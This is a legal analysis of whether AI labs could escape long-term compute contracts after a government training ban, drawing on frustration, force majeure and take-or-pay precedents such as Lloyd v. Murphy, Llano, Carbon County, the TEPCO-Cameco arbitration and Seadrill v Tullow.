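
Suppose the lab in the invented contract may use its $100-million-a-month cluster for anything, but rented it mainly for training. After the ban, it uses the machines to serve customers instead, which is worth $60 million a month. The lab loses $40 million a month, or $1.68 billion over the remaining 42 months. Under *Lloyd* it would almost certainly still owe the full price, because the ban has made the contract unprofitable without destroying most of its value.

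The neon case, *20th Century Lites, Inc. v. Goodman*, would not help much either, because serving customers is how a lab earns most of its money and a judge could hardly call it incidental. The court also distinguished an earlier dispute over a contract to supply electricity to a factory site. The factory burned down, but the customer remained bound because it could have rebuilt or found another use for the power. Computing capacity with no restriction on its use, such as the capacity OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, is about as flexible as electricity.

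The lab would have a better argument if the whole country stopped training at once. With so many spare machines, the value of serving customers on this cluster might fall to $5 million a month. In *Lloyd*, the landlords could show that the site was still valuable because they had quickly found new tenants, but a supplier might find no new customers in a glut. The supplier would answer that falling prices are a normal business risk, and a judge would probably accept that for a modest fall. A 95% fall caused by the ban itself would be harder to dismiss as normal risk.

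### A cluster built and contracted only for training

The case for release is strongest if the contract rules out other ways to use the cluster. Suppose the supplier built the cluster to the lab's design for training runs larger than the ban now allows. The contract calls it a training cluster and forbids the lab to use it for anything else or to sublet it. The supplier promised in its sales documents how quickly the cluster would finish a run of that size. The ban has no end date.

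The lab could then compare itself to the tenant who was allowed to run only a saloon. Just as Goodman used his conversations with the supplier's agent, the lab could use the sales documents to prove that both sides had the same purpose. Since nobody could say when the ban would end, it could also cite the reservoir and neon cases to argue that the contract was over, not just suspended.

The supplier would reply that the lab could still train smaller models, just as Murphy could still sell cars to priority buyers. The lab would answer that running small jobs on an enormous cluster is like lighting a neon sign at noon. This argument is strongest if small runs would cost far less on ordinary rented machines, because the lab would then be paying mainly for a capability it could not legally use.

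The supplier's most effective response would be to write to the lab the day after the ban, waiving the restrictions on use and subletting and perhaps offering a discount. Murphy's landlords did this more than two months after the first order, and Traynor still treated their waiver as significant. A waiver could let the training-only cluster serve customers. To stay released, the lab would have to show that the cluster was badly suited to that work or that nobody wanted it at anything near the price.

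Some suppliers might prefer not to offer a waiver. Frustration releases both sides, and in *Tamplin* the shipowner wanted the contract to end. The customer was willing to keep paying, apparently because it expected the government to pay it more for the ship than it owed the owner. A cloud company that could rent its cluster to someone else at a higher price might similarly argue that a training ban had ended a lab's contract. The lab would then have to argue that the cluster was still useful.

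A lab that won a frustration claim would save up to $4.2 billion but lose the cluster, with no right to get it back when the ban ended. If the lab expected the ban to last a year and computing power to stay scarce, it might prefer to pay $1.2 billion and keep the cluster.

The lab would have a harder time in New York, where courts almost never grant this excuse and the California decisions are not binding. It could cite three wartime New York rulings that Murphy had relied on, in which orders totally prevented tenants from selling the products they had leased their premises to sell. Under California law, a lab with a training-only contract might have close to an even chance if the supplier refused to waive the restrictions. Its chance in New York would probably be well below that, even with the wartime rulings.

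### Whether labs have accepted the risk

Even if the lab had a training-only cluster, the supplier could object that the lab saw a ban coming. Under *Lloyd*, a court can infer that a party accepted a foreseeable risk if the contract did not provide for it. Besides Amodei's proposed legislation, suppliers could cite Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that could cause catastrophic harm. They could also cite the company's prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in the roughly 300-page document and lists possible nationalization among the political risks.

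The lab's best reply comes from another of Traynor's opinions, the Supreme Court of California's *Glenn R. Sewell Sheet Metal, Inc. v. Loverde* (1969). A tenant abandoned a trailer park after county officials ordered him to close it or connect it to the public sewer, which would have cost about $7,500. The tenant lost, but in a footnote Traynor distinguishes whether a risk was foreseeable from whether the parties actually had it in mind. Traynor adds that even a risk they provided for may occur on such a scale, or last so long, that they cannot fairly be said to have contemplated it.

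On that view, a lab that expected regulation did not necessarily accept the risk of a long ban. Most of the public statements concern milder measures, and none of those cited here predicts a halt of several years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The policy paper proposes power over the release of models, which is different from power over training. Even David Linthicum, the analyst who thought investors should have seen intervention coming, told Fortune (2026) in June that he expected that month's standoff to end within 48 hours, with another about six weeks later.

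The prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list every serious danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors. If each warning meant accepting that risk in every contract, a company could hardly ever plead frustration. The supplier would do better to cite concrete events, like those that persuaded Traynor. When Murphy signed, a statute already gave the President the necessary powers and carmakers were already changing what they built.

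Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI training. In the reservoir case, Lord Atkinson thought it important that ministers had received their powers long after the builders signed. OpenAI could make the same point about its May 2025 agreement. But according to the footnote in *Sewell*, some risks are so obvious that nobody would believe the parties had overlooked them. If Congress enacts Amodei's proposal, a lab that afterwards signs a compute contract that doesn't mention a ban will be in Murphy's position.

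Courts have not applied the foreseeability test consistently. Goodman signed a month after Murphy, when war was just as likely, yet the court that released him never asked whether he should have expected it. A year later, in *Aristocrat Highway Displays, Inc. v. Stricklen*, which also concerned an illuminated sign, the court followed *Lloyd* in treating war as a foreseeable risk, and the sign company lost. Goodman might have lost too if his case had come after *Lloyd*.

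A lab's contracts are stronger evidence than its public statements that it accepted the risk of a ban. The trailer park tenant had promised to obey all applicable laws, but the court noted that such a promise does not normally make a tenant responsible for substantial works. He lost because he had also accepted the site as it was and relieved his landlord of repairs. OpenAI's promise to CoreWeave to obey the law would therefore not be enough to show that it had accepted the risk of a training ban. The force majeure clause is a bigger problem for OpenAI because it covers government restrictions but does not excuse payment.

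OpenAI could point to clause 32 in the reservoir contract, whose broad wording did not cover a stoppage of several years. But CoreWeave has the better comparison in *Tamplin*, where the contract named government interference and kept the hire payable. Lord Dunedin's question would also favor CoreWeave, because no builder would have agreed in advance to what the ministry did, while OpenAI did agree to keep paying for working machines despite government restrictions.

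## Take-or-pay fuel contracts when regulators stopped the buyer

Buyers of gas, coal and uranium have committed for years to pay for fixed or minimum quantities, and these contracts are much closer to a lab's compute commitments than the building work, lease and rented sign in the wartime disputes. Regulators later left some of these buyers with no good use for the fuel. A New Mexico potash producer escaped its minimum payments in 1985. An Indiana electric utility tried to escape its contract the next year, failed, and owed $181 million. In 2019 an arbitration tribunal ruled against Japan's largest utility but awarded its supplier less than 6% of the sum claimed. The potash producer won because its contract lowered the minimum bill whenever the producer was unable to receive gas. OpenAI's published contract with CoreWeave has no such term.

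### A pollution rule that cut a plant's need for gas

International Minerals and Chemical Corporation (IMC) ran a potash mine and processing plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico. In 1972 it agreed to buy the plant's gas from Llano, a pipeline company, until mid-1982. Under the take-or-pay contract, IMC had to take an average of at least 4,800 million British thermal units a day or pay for any shortfall at the end of the year. Nine gas-fired evaporators, which boiled water off a mineral solution to make fertilizer, used about 60% of the gas. They also released large amounts of fine dust.

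In December 1978 the state's Environmental Improvement Board limited the dust to 30 pounds an hour. IMC had already considered two exhaust-cleaning devices and a different kind of evaporator, and found technical problems with all three. It experimented with solar evaporation for about a year, gave up, and then replaced the evaporators with a chemical process it had developed. For the last 18 months of the contract, it took less gas than the minimum. A trial judge ordered IMC to pay Llano $3,441,869.79, even though Llano had sold the gas to others at a higher price.

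A federal appeals court reversed that judgment in *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano Incorporated* (1985), in an opinion by Judge Barrett. The court reached opposite results under two clauses of the contract. Clause 15, on force majeure, excused either company for failures caused by "interference of civil and/or military authorities", among other events, but it did not excuse IMC because the company had given inadequate notice. IMC had telephoned Llano to say that it would use less gas during tests, but it never explained that a pollution rule was the reason. The court added that the clause would not have excused IMC even with proper notice, because the rule had not stopped it from paying.

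### The choice between taking and paying

The main argument against a take-or-pay buyer who blames a government order is that the buyer can perform the contract in two ways. It can take the minimum quantity and pay for it, or pay without taking it. When an event blocks one way of performing, US courts generally expect the party to use the other. Barrett treats this as settled law. An order that stops the buyer from taking the gas therefore does not end its duty to pay.

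A compute supplier could make almost the same argument against a lab under a training ban. It would need the argument mainly where the force majeure clause doesn't mention payment, because a clause like OpenAI's already excludes payment from relief.

The argument also weakens IMC's separate defense that the minimum payment was an unenforceable penalty. A penalty punishes a breach, and a buyer who pays instead of taking the fuel has not breached the contract. The court did not need to decide the point.

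But this reasoning is flawed, because a force majeure clause that excuses only the duty to take gives a take-or-pay buyer nothing. That buyer was always free to leave the gas and pay. Two companies that agree to excuse "either party" presumably mean to protect both. Sarosdy (1993), in *May Acid Rain Legislation Excuse Performance Obligations Under Coal Contracts?*, notes that other courts have criticised this part of the *Llano* decision, and cites a 1989 ruling by a federal court in Oklahoma.

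The flaw did little harm in IMC's contract, because a separate clause adjusted the minimum bill after a force majeure event. A lab whose contract had only a general force majeure clause could fairly argue that the supplier's reading made its protection worthless, though New York judges read these clauses narrowly and might well side with the supplier.

The argument also has two limits that better drafting would not remove. It doesn't answer a claim of frustration, because a buyer making that claim already accepts that it can still pay. It also gives little help to a supplier under a compute shutdown order, because a cloud company whose machines are off is not ready to deliver, and according to Barrett, a minimum payment compensates the seller for being ready at all times.

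### The clause that lowered the minimum bill

IMC won on clause 16, which required "an appropriate adjustment in the minimum purchase requirements" if the buyer was "unable to receive gas" for any reason beyond the parties' reasonable control. Llano argued that the adjustment reduced the quantity IMC had to take but not the bill. The court disagreed because the contract based the bill on the minimum quantity. IMC's poor notice did not defeat this claim because clause 16 did not require notice.

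The case then depended on the word "unable". Read literally, it would never have covered IMC, because even if its plant had burned down, IMC could have accepted the gas and vented it into the air. The court called that result absurd and read "unable" to mean "impracticable", which covers extreme or unreasonable difficulty, expense or loss. Since IMC had no technically suitable way to obey the rule and keep its evaporators running, it owed nothing for the gas it did not take.

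A federal court in Kansas took a similar view of cost in 1989. A utility said new monitoring of its sulfur emissions had made the mine's coal unusable, and the mine replied that the utility could install pollution equipment. The equipment would have cost $140 million, according to Sarosdy, and the court refused to dismiss the utility's claim because that cost might be prohibitive.

A lab could make the same argument about "unable", since it can always accept computing power and run pointless calculations on it. Suppose the invented contract included clause 16, training used 60% of the cluster, and the lab could find no other use for that share after a ban. Its bill would fall from $100 million to $40 million a month, saving it $2.52 billion over the remaining 42 months.

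The supplier would answer that the idle chips can serve customers, whereas IMC had no other use for its gas. To win, the lab would need a record like IMC's, showing that it had looked for alternatives and why each had failed. The parties could also dispute the word "appropriate". If the lab used the otherwise idle chips to serve customers at a much lower return, a judge would have to decide whether the lab counted as unable to use them, and how much to cut the bill.

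IMC could also cut its minimum to 70% without a government order if it closed part of its plant and gave six months' notice. In return, it would pay half a cent more per million British thermal units. Anthropic's shortfall payments to Google and Amazon are subject to unpublished adjustments, which could conceivably include something similar.

### Obeying early, and helping to write the rule

If IMC replaced the evaporators, the new rule gave it until the end of 1984 to comply fully, after the gas contract expired. Llano therefore argued that IMC should have stalled. The court refused to reward stalling and said companies that cooperate with regulators deserve encouragement. It also held that government policy "need not be explicitly mandatory to cause impracticability", and cited *Eastern Air Lines*, in which an aircraft maker had given priority to military orders at the government's request.

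In *Llano*, the court thus applied to a buyer a rule that had protected a manufacturer. The decision would most help a lab that stopped a training run after Congress had passed a ban but before the ban took effect. A lab that paused because an official called would have a weaker claim, because IMC was complying early with a binding rule that had a deadline.

The court added that a company loses its excuse if it causes the government's action or colludes in bringing it about. IMC had helped write the dust rule and had been especially instrumental in obtaining the option with the later deadline. The court did not count this as collusion, because the rule protected public health and IMC had simply cooperated.

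That distinction could matter to labs, whose leaders have publicly asked for regulation. A supplier might argue that Anthropic brought a training ban on itself, since Amodei had proposed the power to impose one. On the reasoning in *Llano*, a lab probably would not lose its excuse by openly supporting a safety law, but it almost certainly would if it privately asked an official for an order that would free it from a compute contract.

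### An order that only made the coal a bad bargain

In 1978 Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO) agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from Carbon County Coal, whose Wyoming mine had no other customer. The price started at $24 a ton, could rise but not fall below a floor, and had reached $44 by 1985. Meanwhile, NIPSCO could now buy electricity from neighboring utilities for less than it cost to burn this coal. The Indiana Public Service Commission ordered NIPSCO to do so wherever possible, so the company could not expect to recover the cost of the coal from its customers.

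NIPSCO stopped accepting the coal and asked a federal court to release it from the contract. It lost, and a jury awarded Carbon County $181 million. The appeals court upheld the award in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986), with Posner writing the opinion.

NIPSCO's force majeure clause was much broader than OpenAI's. It let NIPSCO stop taking deliveries if orders of a civil authority "wholly or partly" prevented it from "utilizing" the coal. But NIPSCO could still burn every ton under the Commission's orders. It just couldn't charge customers for its expensive choice. Posner added that it would have been a true case of force majeure if the Commission had closed one of NIPSCO's plants because of a safety or pollution hazard.

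A training ban adopted for safety reasons looks a lot like that example. A lab with NIPSCO's clause would have a strong claim, because the clause protected the buyer's *use* of what it bought, and a ban on training directly restricts use. If the clause said "receiving" instead, the lab would lose most of that protection, because it could still receive computing power during a ban.

Rules milder than a pause are closer to the orders NIPSCO faced. If a law required months of outside testing before a lab could release a model, each training run would earn less, but the lab could still carry it out. Under *Carbon County*, the lab would probably owe its full compute bill, even with a clause as broad as NIPSCO's.

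### Who takes the risk under a fixed price

NIPSCO also pleaded frustration of purpose. Posner explained that buyers need this defense because they usually only have to pay, and paying is rarely impracticable. A buyer may run out of money, but few sellers mean to accept that risk.

Judge Posner restated the test that he and Andrew Rosenfield had proposed in 1977, which puts a risk on the party better able to bear it. But he held that the excuses for nonperformance have no role where the contract has already assigned the risk, and that decided the case. A fixed price assigns the risk of rising prices to the seller and the risk of falling prices to the buyer, and NIPSCO had also accepted a price floor. The contract still bound NIPSCO although a government agency had helped to make it unattractive, since government was "a pervasive factor in the economy".

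Posner argues that Henry was excused in *Krell v. Henry* because Krell could let the flat again at the same high price for the new coronation date, so Henry could not have meant to insure him against a postponement. On that reasoning, a customer's case is stronger when the supplier can easily find another buyer. In *Lloyd v. Murphy*, however, easy reletting hurt the tenant because it showed that the site was still valuable. A lab paused alone when compute is scarce would therefore want the court to follow Posner, while a lab paused together with all its rivals would do better under *Lloyd*.

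Sarosdy objects that Posner, in his remark about government, overlooked the Restatement's special rule for official orders. Sarosdy adds that the court did not need the remark to decide the case, because the Commission's orders had not made anything impracticable.

A compute supplier could still use the fuel-contract precedent to its advantage. Compute contracts commonly fix the price for years, so the supplier would argue that the lab had bet on computing power staying valuable and had lost. The lab would reply that a fall in price is different from a law against using the product. The lab would be right about a cluster that is useful only for the banned training runs. If the cluster can still serve customers, a nationwide ban would mostly lower its market price, and a fixed-price contract puts that risk on the buyer.

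### Uranium for idle reactors

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owns the Fukushima nuclear plant, where an earthquake and tsunami caused a disaster in March 2011. Two years earlier, TEPCO had signed a long-term contract to buy uranium from Cameco, a Canadian mining company. After the disaster, TEPCO's reactors stood idle, and much stricter safety rules kept them from restarting.

On January 24, 2017, TEPCO gave notice that it was ending its uranium contract with Cameco, and it refused the delivery due on February 1. World Nuclear News' *Cameco to contest Tepco's termination of supply contract* reports that the termination affected about 9.3 million pounds of uranium, which Cameco was to deliver by 2028 for about C$1.3 billion.

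TEPCO said its contract with Cameco allowed it to leave once a force majeure event had lasted more than 18 months, according to the University of Sydney's *Further Fallout from the Fukushima Disasters* (2017). It cited the disaster and the regulations that followed, which had stopped it from operating its plants. But Cameco's chief executive, Tim Gitzel, told The Northern Miner in *Japanese utility Tepco ends contract, Cameco to pursue legal rights* that TEPCO wanted to leave because it disliked the terms it had accepted, particularly the price.

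Cameco took the dispute to arbitration in May 2017. It first asked for US$681.9 million (Mining Weekly, *Tokyo Electric says Canada's Cameco seeks $682m in damages*) and later for about US$700 million. Hughes Hubbard (2019), one of the law firms that represented TEPCO, says the tribunal sat in Tokyo under International Chamber of Commerce rules and ruled on July 9, 2019. The tribunal rejected TEPCO's force majeure argument and held it liable for ending the contract. But it awarded Cameco only US$40.3 million, according to Cameco (2019).

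Both sides presented this as a win. TEPCO's other law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2019), announced that the tribunal had denied 94% of the claim. Cameco (2019) said in its quarterly results that it was also entitled to about US$5 million for costs, expenses and interest. Neither company could appeal.

A confidentiality order covers the decision, so the tribunal's reasons for rejecting force majeure are unknown. TEPCO had accepted and paid for 2.2 million pounds of uranium since 2014, while its reactors were idle. This probably weakened its case, because it suggests that the regulations had not prevented it from buying. Uranium also keeps for years, so TEPCO could have stored it or tried to sell it. A paused lab can't store unused computing time, which makes its case somewhat more sympathetic than TEPCO's, though the lab would not necessarily be excused.

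This dispute comes closest to testing the boldest argument open to OpenAI, that it could end an order with CoreWeave because a government had stopped it from training for 30 days. TEPCO had a right to terminate after a long force majeure event and relied on a ban on its own use of the product, but it lost. A private award does not bind any court, and the wording of TEPCO's clause may have differed from OpenAI's in ways that mattered. Still, Gitzel said in Cameco's *Second Quarter 2019 Results Conference Call Transcript* (2019) that two arbitrations had now rejected Fukushima as a reason to cancel a uranium contract.

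### Why the award was so small

Cameco recovered the full value of the contract in the earlier arbitration. In the second, the tribunal found a breach but awarded less than the contract's full value, and Gitzel told investors that the company could not explain why. The only public explanation is Cameco's statement that the tribunal based the damages on how it interpreted losses under the agreement.

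The size of the claim is easier to reconstruct. The remaining deliveries to TEPCO were priced at an average of about C$140 a pound, or a little over US$100. An analyst on Cameco's call put the long-term market price at US$30 to US$32. Across 9.3 million pounds, that gap comes to roughly US$700 million. So Cameco probably asked for the usual measure of a seller's loss, the contract price minus the market price on everything it had still to deliver.

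By the same calculation, the award equals the value of only seven or eight months of deliveries. The tribunal may have thought that TEPCO could soon have lawfully reduced or ended its purchases. The contract may have limited the losses that Cameco could recover, or the tribunal may have expected Cameco to do more to reduce them. No public information favors one of these explanations over the others.

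*Carbon County* used a different measure of damages because nobody else wanted that coal. The mine's owners received the contract price minus the cost of mining it. The $181 million verdict was roughly 18% of the approximately $1 billion NIPSCO would have owed over the life of the contract, partly because the jury discounted future profits to present value. The court also refused to order NIPSCO to keep buying the coal, since that would have kept an uneconomic mine open.

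A cloud company would save much less than a mine does when its customer leaves. It has already bought the chips and put up the building, so it avoids little besides electricity and some staff costs. The table applies these approaches to a lab that wrongly abandons the invented contract with 42 payments left. It assumes that the supplier saves 15% of the price if the machines stand idle, and it ignores interest and discounting.

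| Basis for damages | What the lab would owe |
|---|---|
| Every remaining payment | $4.2 billion |
| Remaining payments less the supplier's savings, with no new customer | $3.57 billion |
| Remaining payments less rent from a new customer at $60 million a month | $1.68 billion |
| The same share of the claim that TEPCO had to pay | About $240 million |

A lab would be reckless to plan on an award as low as TEPCO's, because the contract in that case is not public and CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI has its own formula for what OpenAI owes after a termination for non-payment. But the range of awards is wide enough to affect a negotiation, since a supplier confident of winning on liability may still settle if it is unsure how much it would collect.

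### What regulators did to the gas pipelines

The largest group of take-or-pay disputes arose in the 1980s, when US pipeline companies had committed to buy expensive gas in far larger volumes than they could sell. They had signed long-term contracts during the shortages of the 1970s to secure supplies. A US Department of Justice brief describes one contract that required a pipeline to pay for at least 90% of a set annual volume, regardless of how much it took.

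The pipelines had passed much of this risk on to their own customers, the local gas companies, which had also promised them minimum payments. In 1984 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) removed most of that protection with Order 380, which freed the customers from paying the variable cost of gas they did not take. Order 436, a year later, pushed pipelines to carry gas that customers had bought elsewhere. The pipelines could now lose customers while their suppliers continued to bill them. A pause could put labs in the same position with their own customers and compute suppliers.

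Many pipelines pleaded force majeure. Sarosdy shows that the results depended heavily on wording, and on whether the judge blamed the regulator or the market:

- One pipeline, ANR, had contracts that listed government orders and even covered some failures by its customers to take gas. A federal court in Oklahoma held that Order 380 was a force majeure event under those terms, but left for trial whether it had made ANR unable to perform. At least five other ANR cases went the same way.
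- A court in Illinois distinguished *Carbon County*, because FERC had restructured the whole industry and its rules had themselves caused the low price of gas.
- The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that being unable to sell gas at a profit is not force majeure, although the contract in question listed a failure of "markets".
- A court in Mississippi said that producers had wanted take-or-pay contracts precisely to guarantee payment if the market changed.

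Most of the pipelines' successes were rulings that let their cases go to trial. Judges tended to be hostile when the buyer's real complaint was price, and one appeals court approved sanctions against an oil buyer for raising force majeure at all. Another said that a buyer who wanted protection from falling prices should have bargained for a "market-out" clause, which lets it pay less when the market drops.

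One ruling from these disputes would help labs on a separate issue, whether a pause was foreseeable. A producer argued that ANR should have foreseen new regulation because the industry was already heavily regulated. The court answered that ANR could perhaps foresee *some* government action, but not its exact nature, timing and effect. A lab could say the same about a training ban if its supplier cited years of public warnings about AI.

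### How the pipelines and producers settled

Most of the gas disputes ended in settlements. In a buyout, the pipeline paid the producer a lump sum to end the contract. In a buydown, it paid for a lower price or a smaller minimum purchase, and the contract continued. Producers had strong claims but generally accepted much less than the contracts entitled them to, because a bankrupt pipeline could not pay them and they needed pipelines to carry their gas to new customers.

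FERC then had to decide who would pay for the settlements. In 1987 a federal appeals court sent Order 436 back to it, partly because it had done so little about the take-or-pay contracts. FERC replied that year with Order 500. A pipeline that agreed to absorb between 25% and 50% of its settlement costs could charge its customers an equal share as a fixed fee, and recover anything left through a surcharge on the gas it moved. For a $100 million buyout, the two ends of the range worked out as follows:

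| Share the pipeline absorbed | Pipeline's own cost | Fixed fee to customers | Surcharge on gas moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $50 million | None |

Under the order, a producer that wanted a pipeline to carry its gas also generally had to credit that gas against what the pipeline owed it under take-or-pay. FERC at first divided the fixed fee among customers according to how much each had cut its purchases, but the courts rejected that method and FERC had to find another.

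Labs and cloud companies would probably renegotiate for similar reasons. A supplier that pushes a large lab into bankruptcy loses its best customer, one that would want chips again when the pause ended. FERC could spread the cost because it regulated what pipelines charged, but no agency sets the price of cloud computing. Without a new law, the lab, the supplier and the supplier's lenders would have to divide the loss.

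Legislators can also decide in advance whether a new rule excuses a buyer. When Congress ordered power plants to cut their sulfur emissions in 1990, many utilities still had long-term contracts for high-sulfur coal. One paragraph of the law provided that nothing in that paragraph would count as force majeure or impracticability under existing coal contracts. Sarosdy notes that the provision's scope was unclear because it referred only to "this paragraph", not the whole program. Congress could put a similar sentence in a law that bans training, or one that excuses the labs. Either would avoid the argument over what "unable" means.

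## Drilling bans and fishing licences: proving that the order caused the failure

A customer can be subject to a genuine government order, have a contract that covers such orders, and still lose in court because something else also stopped it from meeting its obligations. An oil company that had hired a rig off Ghana lost this way in 2018 and had to pay the rig's owner more than $250 million. In 1935 a Canadian fishing company lost because it had chosen which of its trawlers would go without a licence. That case matters most to labs that rent from several suppliers, since a cap on total training would let them choose whose machines to leave idle. When the US government halted deepwater drilling in 2010, two oil companies avoided going to court by agreeing on a reduced rate with the owner of their rigs.

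### The idle rig off Ghana

Tullow, an oil company, hired the rig West Leo from Seadrill until June 2018 for about $600,000 a day. It planned to use the rig first at TEN, a group of oilfields off Ghana, and then at new wells around another field, Jubilee. Neighboring Côte d'Ivoire claimed the water over TEN, and in April 2015 an international tribunal ordered Ghana to prevent new drilling there while it considered the dispute. Ghana passed the order on to Tullow, which could still finish wells it had already started.

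That work kept the rig busy until October 2016. But in February 2016 engineers found a serious fault in the vessel that processed Jubilee's oil, and Ghana held back its approval for the new wells there. Tullow had no further work scheduled for the rig. It declared force majeure, waited 60 days and ended the contract in December.

The contract let Tullow keep the rig on standby for 95% of the full rate, suspend the work for 70%, or leave at any time by paying 60% for every remaining day. Clause 27, on force majeure, let it leave without that fee if a listed event, such as a "drilling moratorium imposed by the government", stopped it from performing for 60 consecutive days. If the invented compute contract had these terms, a lab leaving with 42 months left would pay $2.52 billion at the 60% rate, or nothing for those months if it proved force majeure.

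Tullow had to pay, although Mr Justice Teare accepted in *Seadrill Ghana Operations Ltd v Tullow Ghana Ltd* (2018) that Ghana had imposed a moratorium, even though its letter only invited Tullow to take appropriate steps. Both sides knew that Ghana expected Tullow to obey. A lab that received a politely worded letter could cite this case, but Ghana's letter passed on a binding order, which a simple request to pause would not do.

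Seadrill had claimed $277.4 million, and the judge disallowed only some value-added tax. Seadrill's lawyers, Haynes and Boone, put the judgment at $273 million plus interest, while Tullow put it at about $254 million, according to Hart Energy.

### Two causes, and only one in the clause

Teare compared Tullow's rig schedules from just before and just after the tribunal's order and found them almost the same; the order had removed one well. On the day of the order, a Tullow vice president wrote that it was "business as usual". The rig later stood idle partly because of the moratorium at TEN and partly because Ghana had not approved the wells around Jubilee. Clause 27 covered only the moratorium, and Teare read it as excusing Tullow only if a listed event was the sole effective cause of its failure to perform. The test depends on how each clause is worded, according to the Judiciary of England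 and Wales' summary of the case (2018), so other contracts may be less strict.

A lab's training schedules would be the equivalent evidence. Suppose the lab in the invented contract had planned to stop training on the cluster after 18 months and use it to serve a new model. That month, the government bans training and separately refuses to let the lab release the model. If the contract's clause lists only training bans, the supplier can argue that the refusal, rather than the ban, left the cluster idle. It could make the same argument if the cause were a power failure or a shortage of customers.

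A broader list would help. The general wording on government restrictions in OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave would probably cover both the ban and the refusal, as well as both of Tullow's problems. It still would not excuse payment.

Teare also held that Tullow could not rely on clause 27 without giving notice. Seadrill complained that Tullow had waited until March 2016, almost 11 months after the order. Teare thought that was soon enough, because in 2015 Tullow had no realistic reason to expect that the order would leave the rig without work. A lab that can still fill its cluster could probably delay notice too, although it would have less time if its contract set a fixed deadline.

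The content of the notice is harder to get right. In an earlier English case, a seller gave notice of one cause but not another and lost its force majeure defense. Tullow's notice named both the moratorium and the lack of approval for Jubilee, and Teare then cited it as evidence that there had been two causes. A lab with a narrow clause would risk having its notice fail if it left out a cause, but by naming every cause it would concede that the ban was not the only one.

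Teare also asked which contractual duty the moratorium had stopped Tullow from performing. Tullow named its duty to give Seadrill a drilling program before each well, and Teare assumed, without deciding, that this was enough. A lab usually has no duty to give its supplier such instructions. At first, Tullow also argued that 60 days of moratorium entitled it to end the contract even if the moratorium had not affected any duty. Teare rejected that reading. His ruling weakens OpenAI's argument that 30 days without training would let it end an order with CoreWeave, though a New York court would not have to follow it.

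### Work the customer would rather not do

Tullow would have lost even if the moratorium had been the only cause, because clause 27 required it to use reasonable endeavours to get around the problem. Tullow said there was no business case for using the rig elsewhere, but Teare replied that it also had to consider Seadrill's interest in getting work for the rig, and that extra cost or a lower profit was not enough to excuse it. He relied on Lord Devlin's example of a shipper who may load wheat, barley or flour. If the government bans wheat exports, the shipper must load barley or flour.

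The judge went through the possible jobs one by one. The last column gives a rough equivalent for a lab under a training ban.

| Job for the rig | Tullow's objection | Did Tullow have to do it? | Equivalent for a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair two Jubilee wells | $50 million to $60 million each, and not urgent | Yes | Testing and maintenance it had postponed |
| Finish a water-injection well at Jubilee | Uncertain benefit; partners had refused | Yes | A permitted project that investors dislike |
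| Finish a gas well at TEN | No agreement to sell the gas; partners had refused | Yes | Serving a model before customers have signed up |
| Finish a water-injection well at TEN | It supported a well that Tullow could not drill | No | Preparing for a training run that the ban forbids |
| Work on another operator's wells | Not Tullow's responsibility | No | Offering the cluster to a rival |

The ruling on the repairs is the most demanding. Teare accepted that Tullow could safely leave them until 2018, but Tullow had to do them eventually and had an idle rig in October 2016. The partners' refusal did not help Tullow because it had signed the contract on their behalf. A lab is unlikely to do better by arguing that its own board refused to fund permitted work.

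The duty has limits. Tullow did not have to spend $60 million on a well that might never be useful, so a lab would not have to run pointless calculations to keep its chips busy. But if it could earn $60 million a month by serving customers on a cluster that cost $100 million, it would probably have to serve them and keep paying for the cluster. The lab would also bear the burden of proof. International Minerals, the potash producer, had a record of the alternatives it had tried, but Teare saw no document from the time showing that Tullow had considered its duty to Seadrill.

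### Evidence that the customer wanted to leave anyway

By the end of 2016, the market rate for rigs like West Leo had fallen to between $150,000 and $200,000 a day, at most a third of what Tullow was paying. Some Tullow staff referred to "Project Voldemort", which a Tullow manager agreed in court was all about ending the rig contract through force majeure. A director had asked by email whether Tullow could use the tribunal's order to do this "with a bit of manipulation".

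Teare was not surprised that Tullow had looked for a way out, and he said the real question was whether the clause applied. A customer with a selfish motive can therefore still have a valid claim. The emails still damaged Tullow's case, because Teare generally believed the documents where Tullow's witnesses contradicted them. He also noted that by October 2016 Tullow no longer wanted to drill the new wells around Jubilee, which made it harder to blame the moratorium for the idle rig.

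Labs could more easily prove that the order caused their failure to buy if computing power were still scarce. Anthropic has been paying extra for short-term computing, so a supplier could hardly claim that Anthropic had been looking for an excuse to use less. After a national ban, prices might fall so far that every lab would want to leave its contracts, and suppliers would search a lab's emails for signs of that motive. The lab's best evidence would be records from before anyone expected a ban, such as approved budgets and start dates for the training runs it had to cancel.

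### Choosing which machines stand idle

Maritime National Fish hired the steam trawler St. Cuthbert from Ocean Trawlers. According to Lord Wright's judgment in *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), the charter allowed the company to use the ship only for fishing. It continued from year to year unless one side gave three months' notice. The ship could fish only with an otter trawl, a type of net that required a government licence. The company wanted licences for five trawlers, but the Canadian authorities granted only three. The company gave those licences to other ships and argued that the law had frustrated the St. Cuthbert's charter.

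The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, ruled for the ship's owner. The company lost because it had chosen to license other ships, and the court called the loss of the licence "a self induced frustration", according to swarb.co.uk's summary of *Maritime National Fish Ltd v Ocean Trawlers Ltd*. Apart from that choice, the company had a better argument than most labs would, because its contract allowed only one use and the licensing law had blocked that use. But it had renewed the charter in 1932, three years after Canada introduced the licence requirement, as Lloyd's Law Reports' *Ocean Trawlers, Ltd., v. Maritime National Fish, Ltd* (1935) records. The owner could therefore say the company had known the risk.

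Suppose a lab rents three identical training clusters from three suppliers for $100 million a month each, and a new law caps its total training at what one cluster can do, so two must stop training. Whichever two the lab picks, their owners can argue that the lab, not the law, chose them. The lab could then owe all three suppliers the full $300 million a month for a third of the training.

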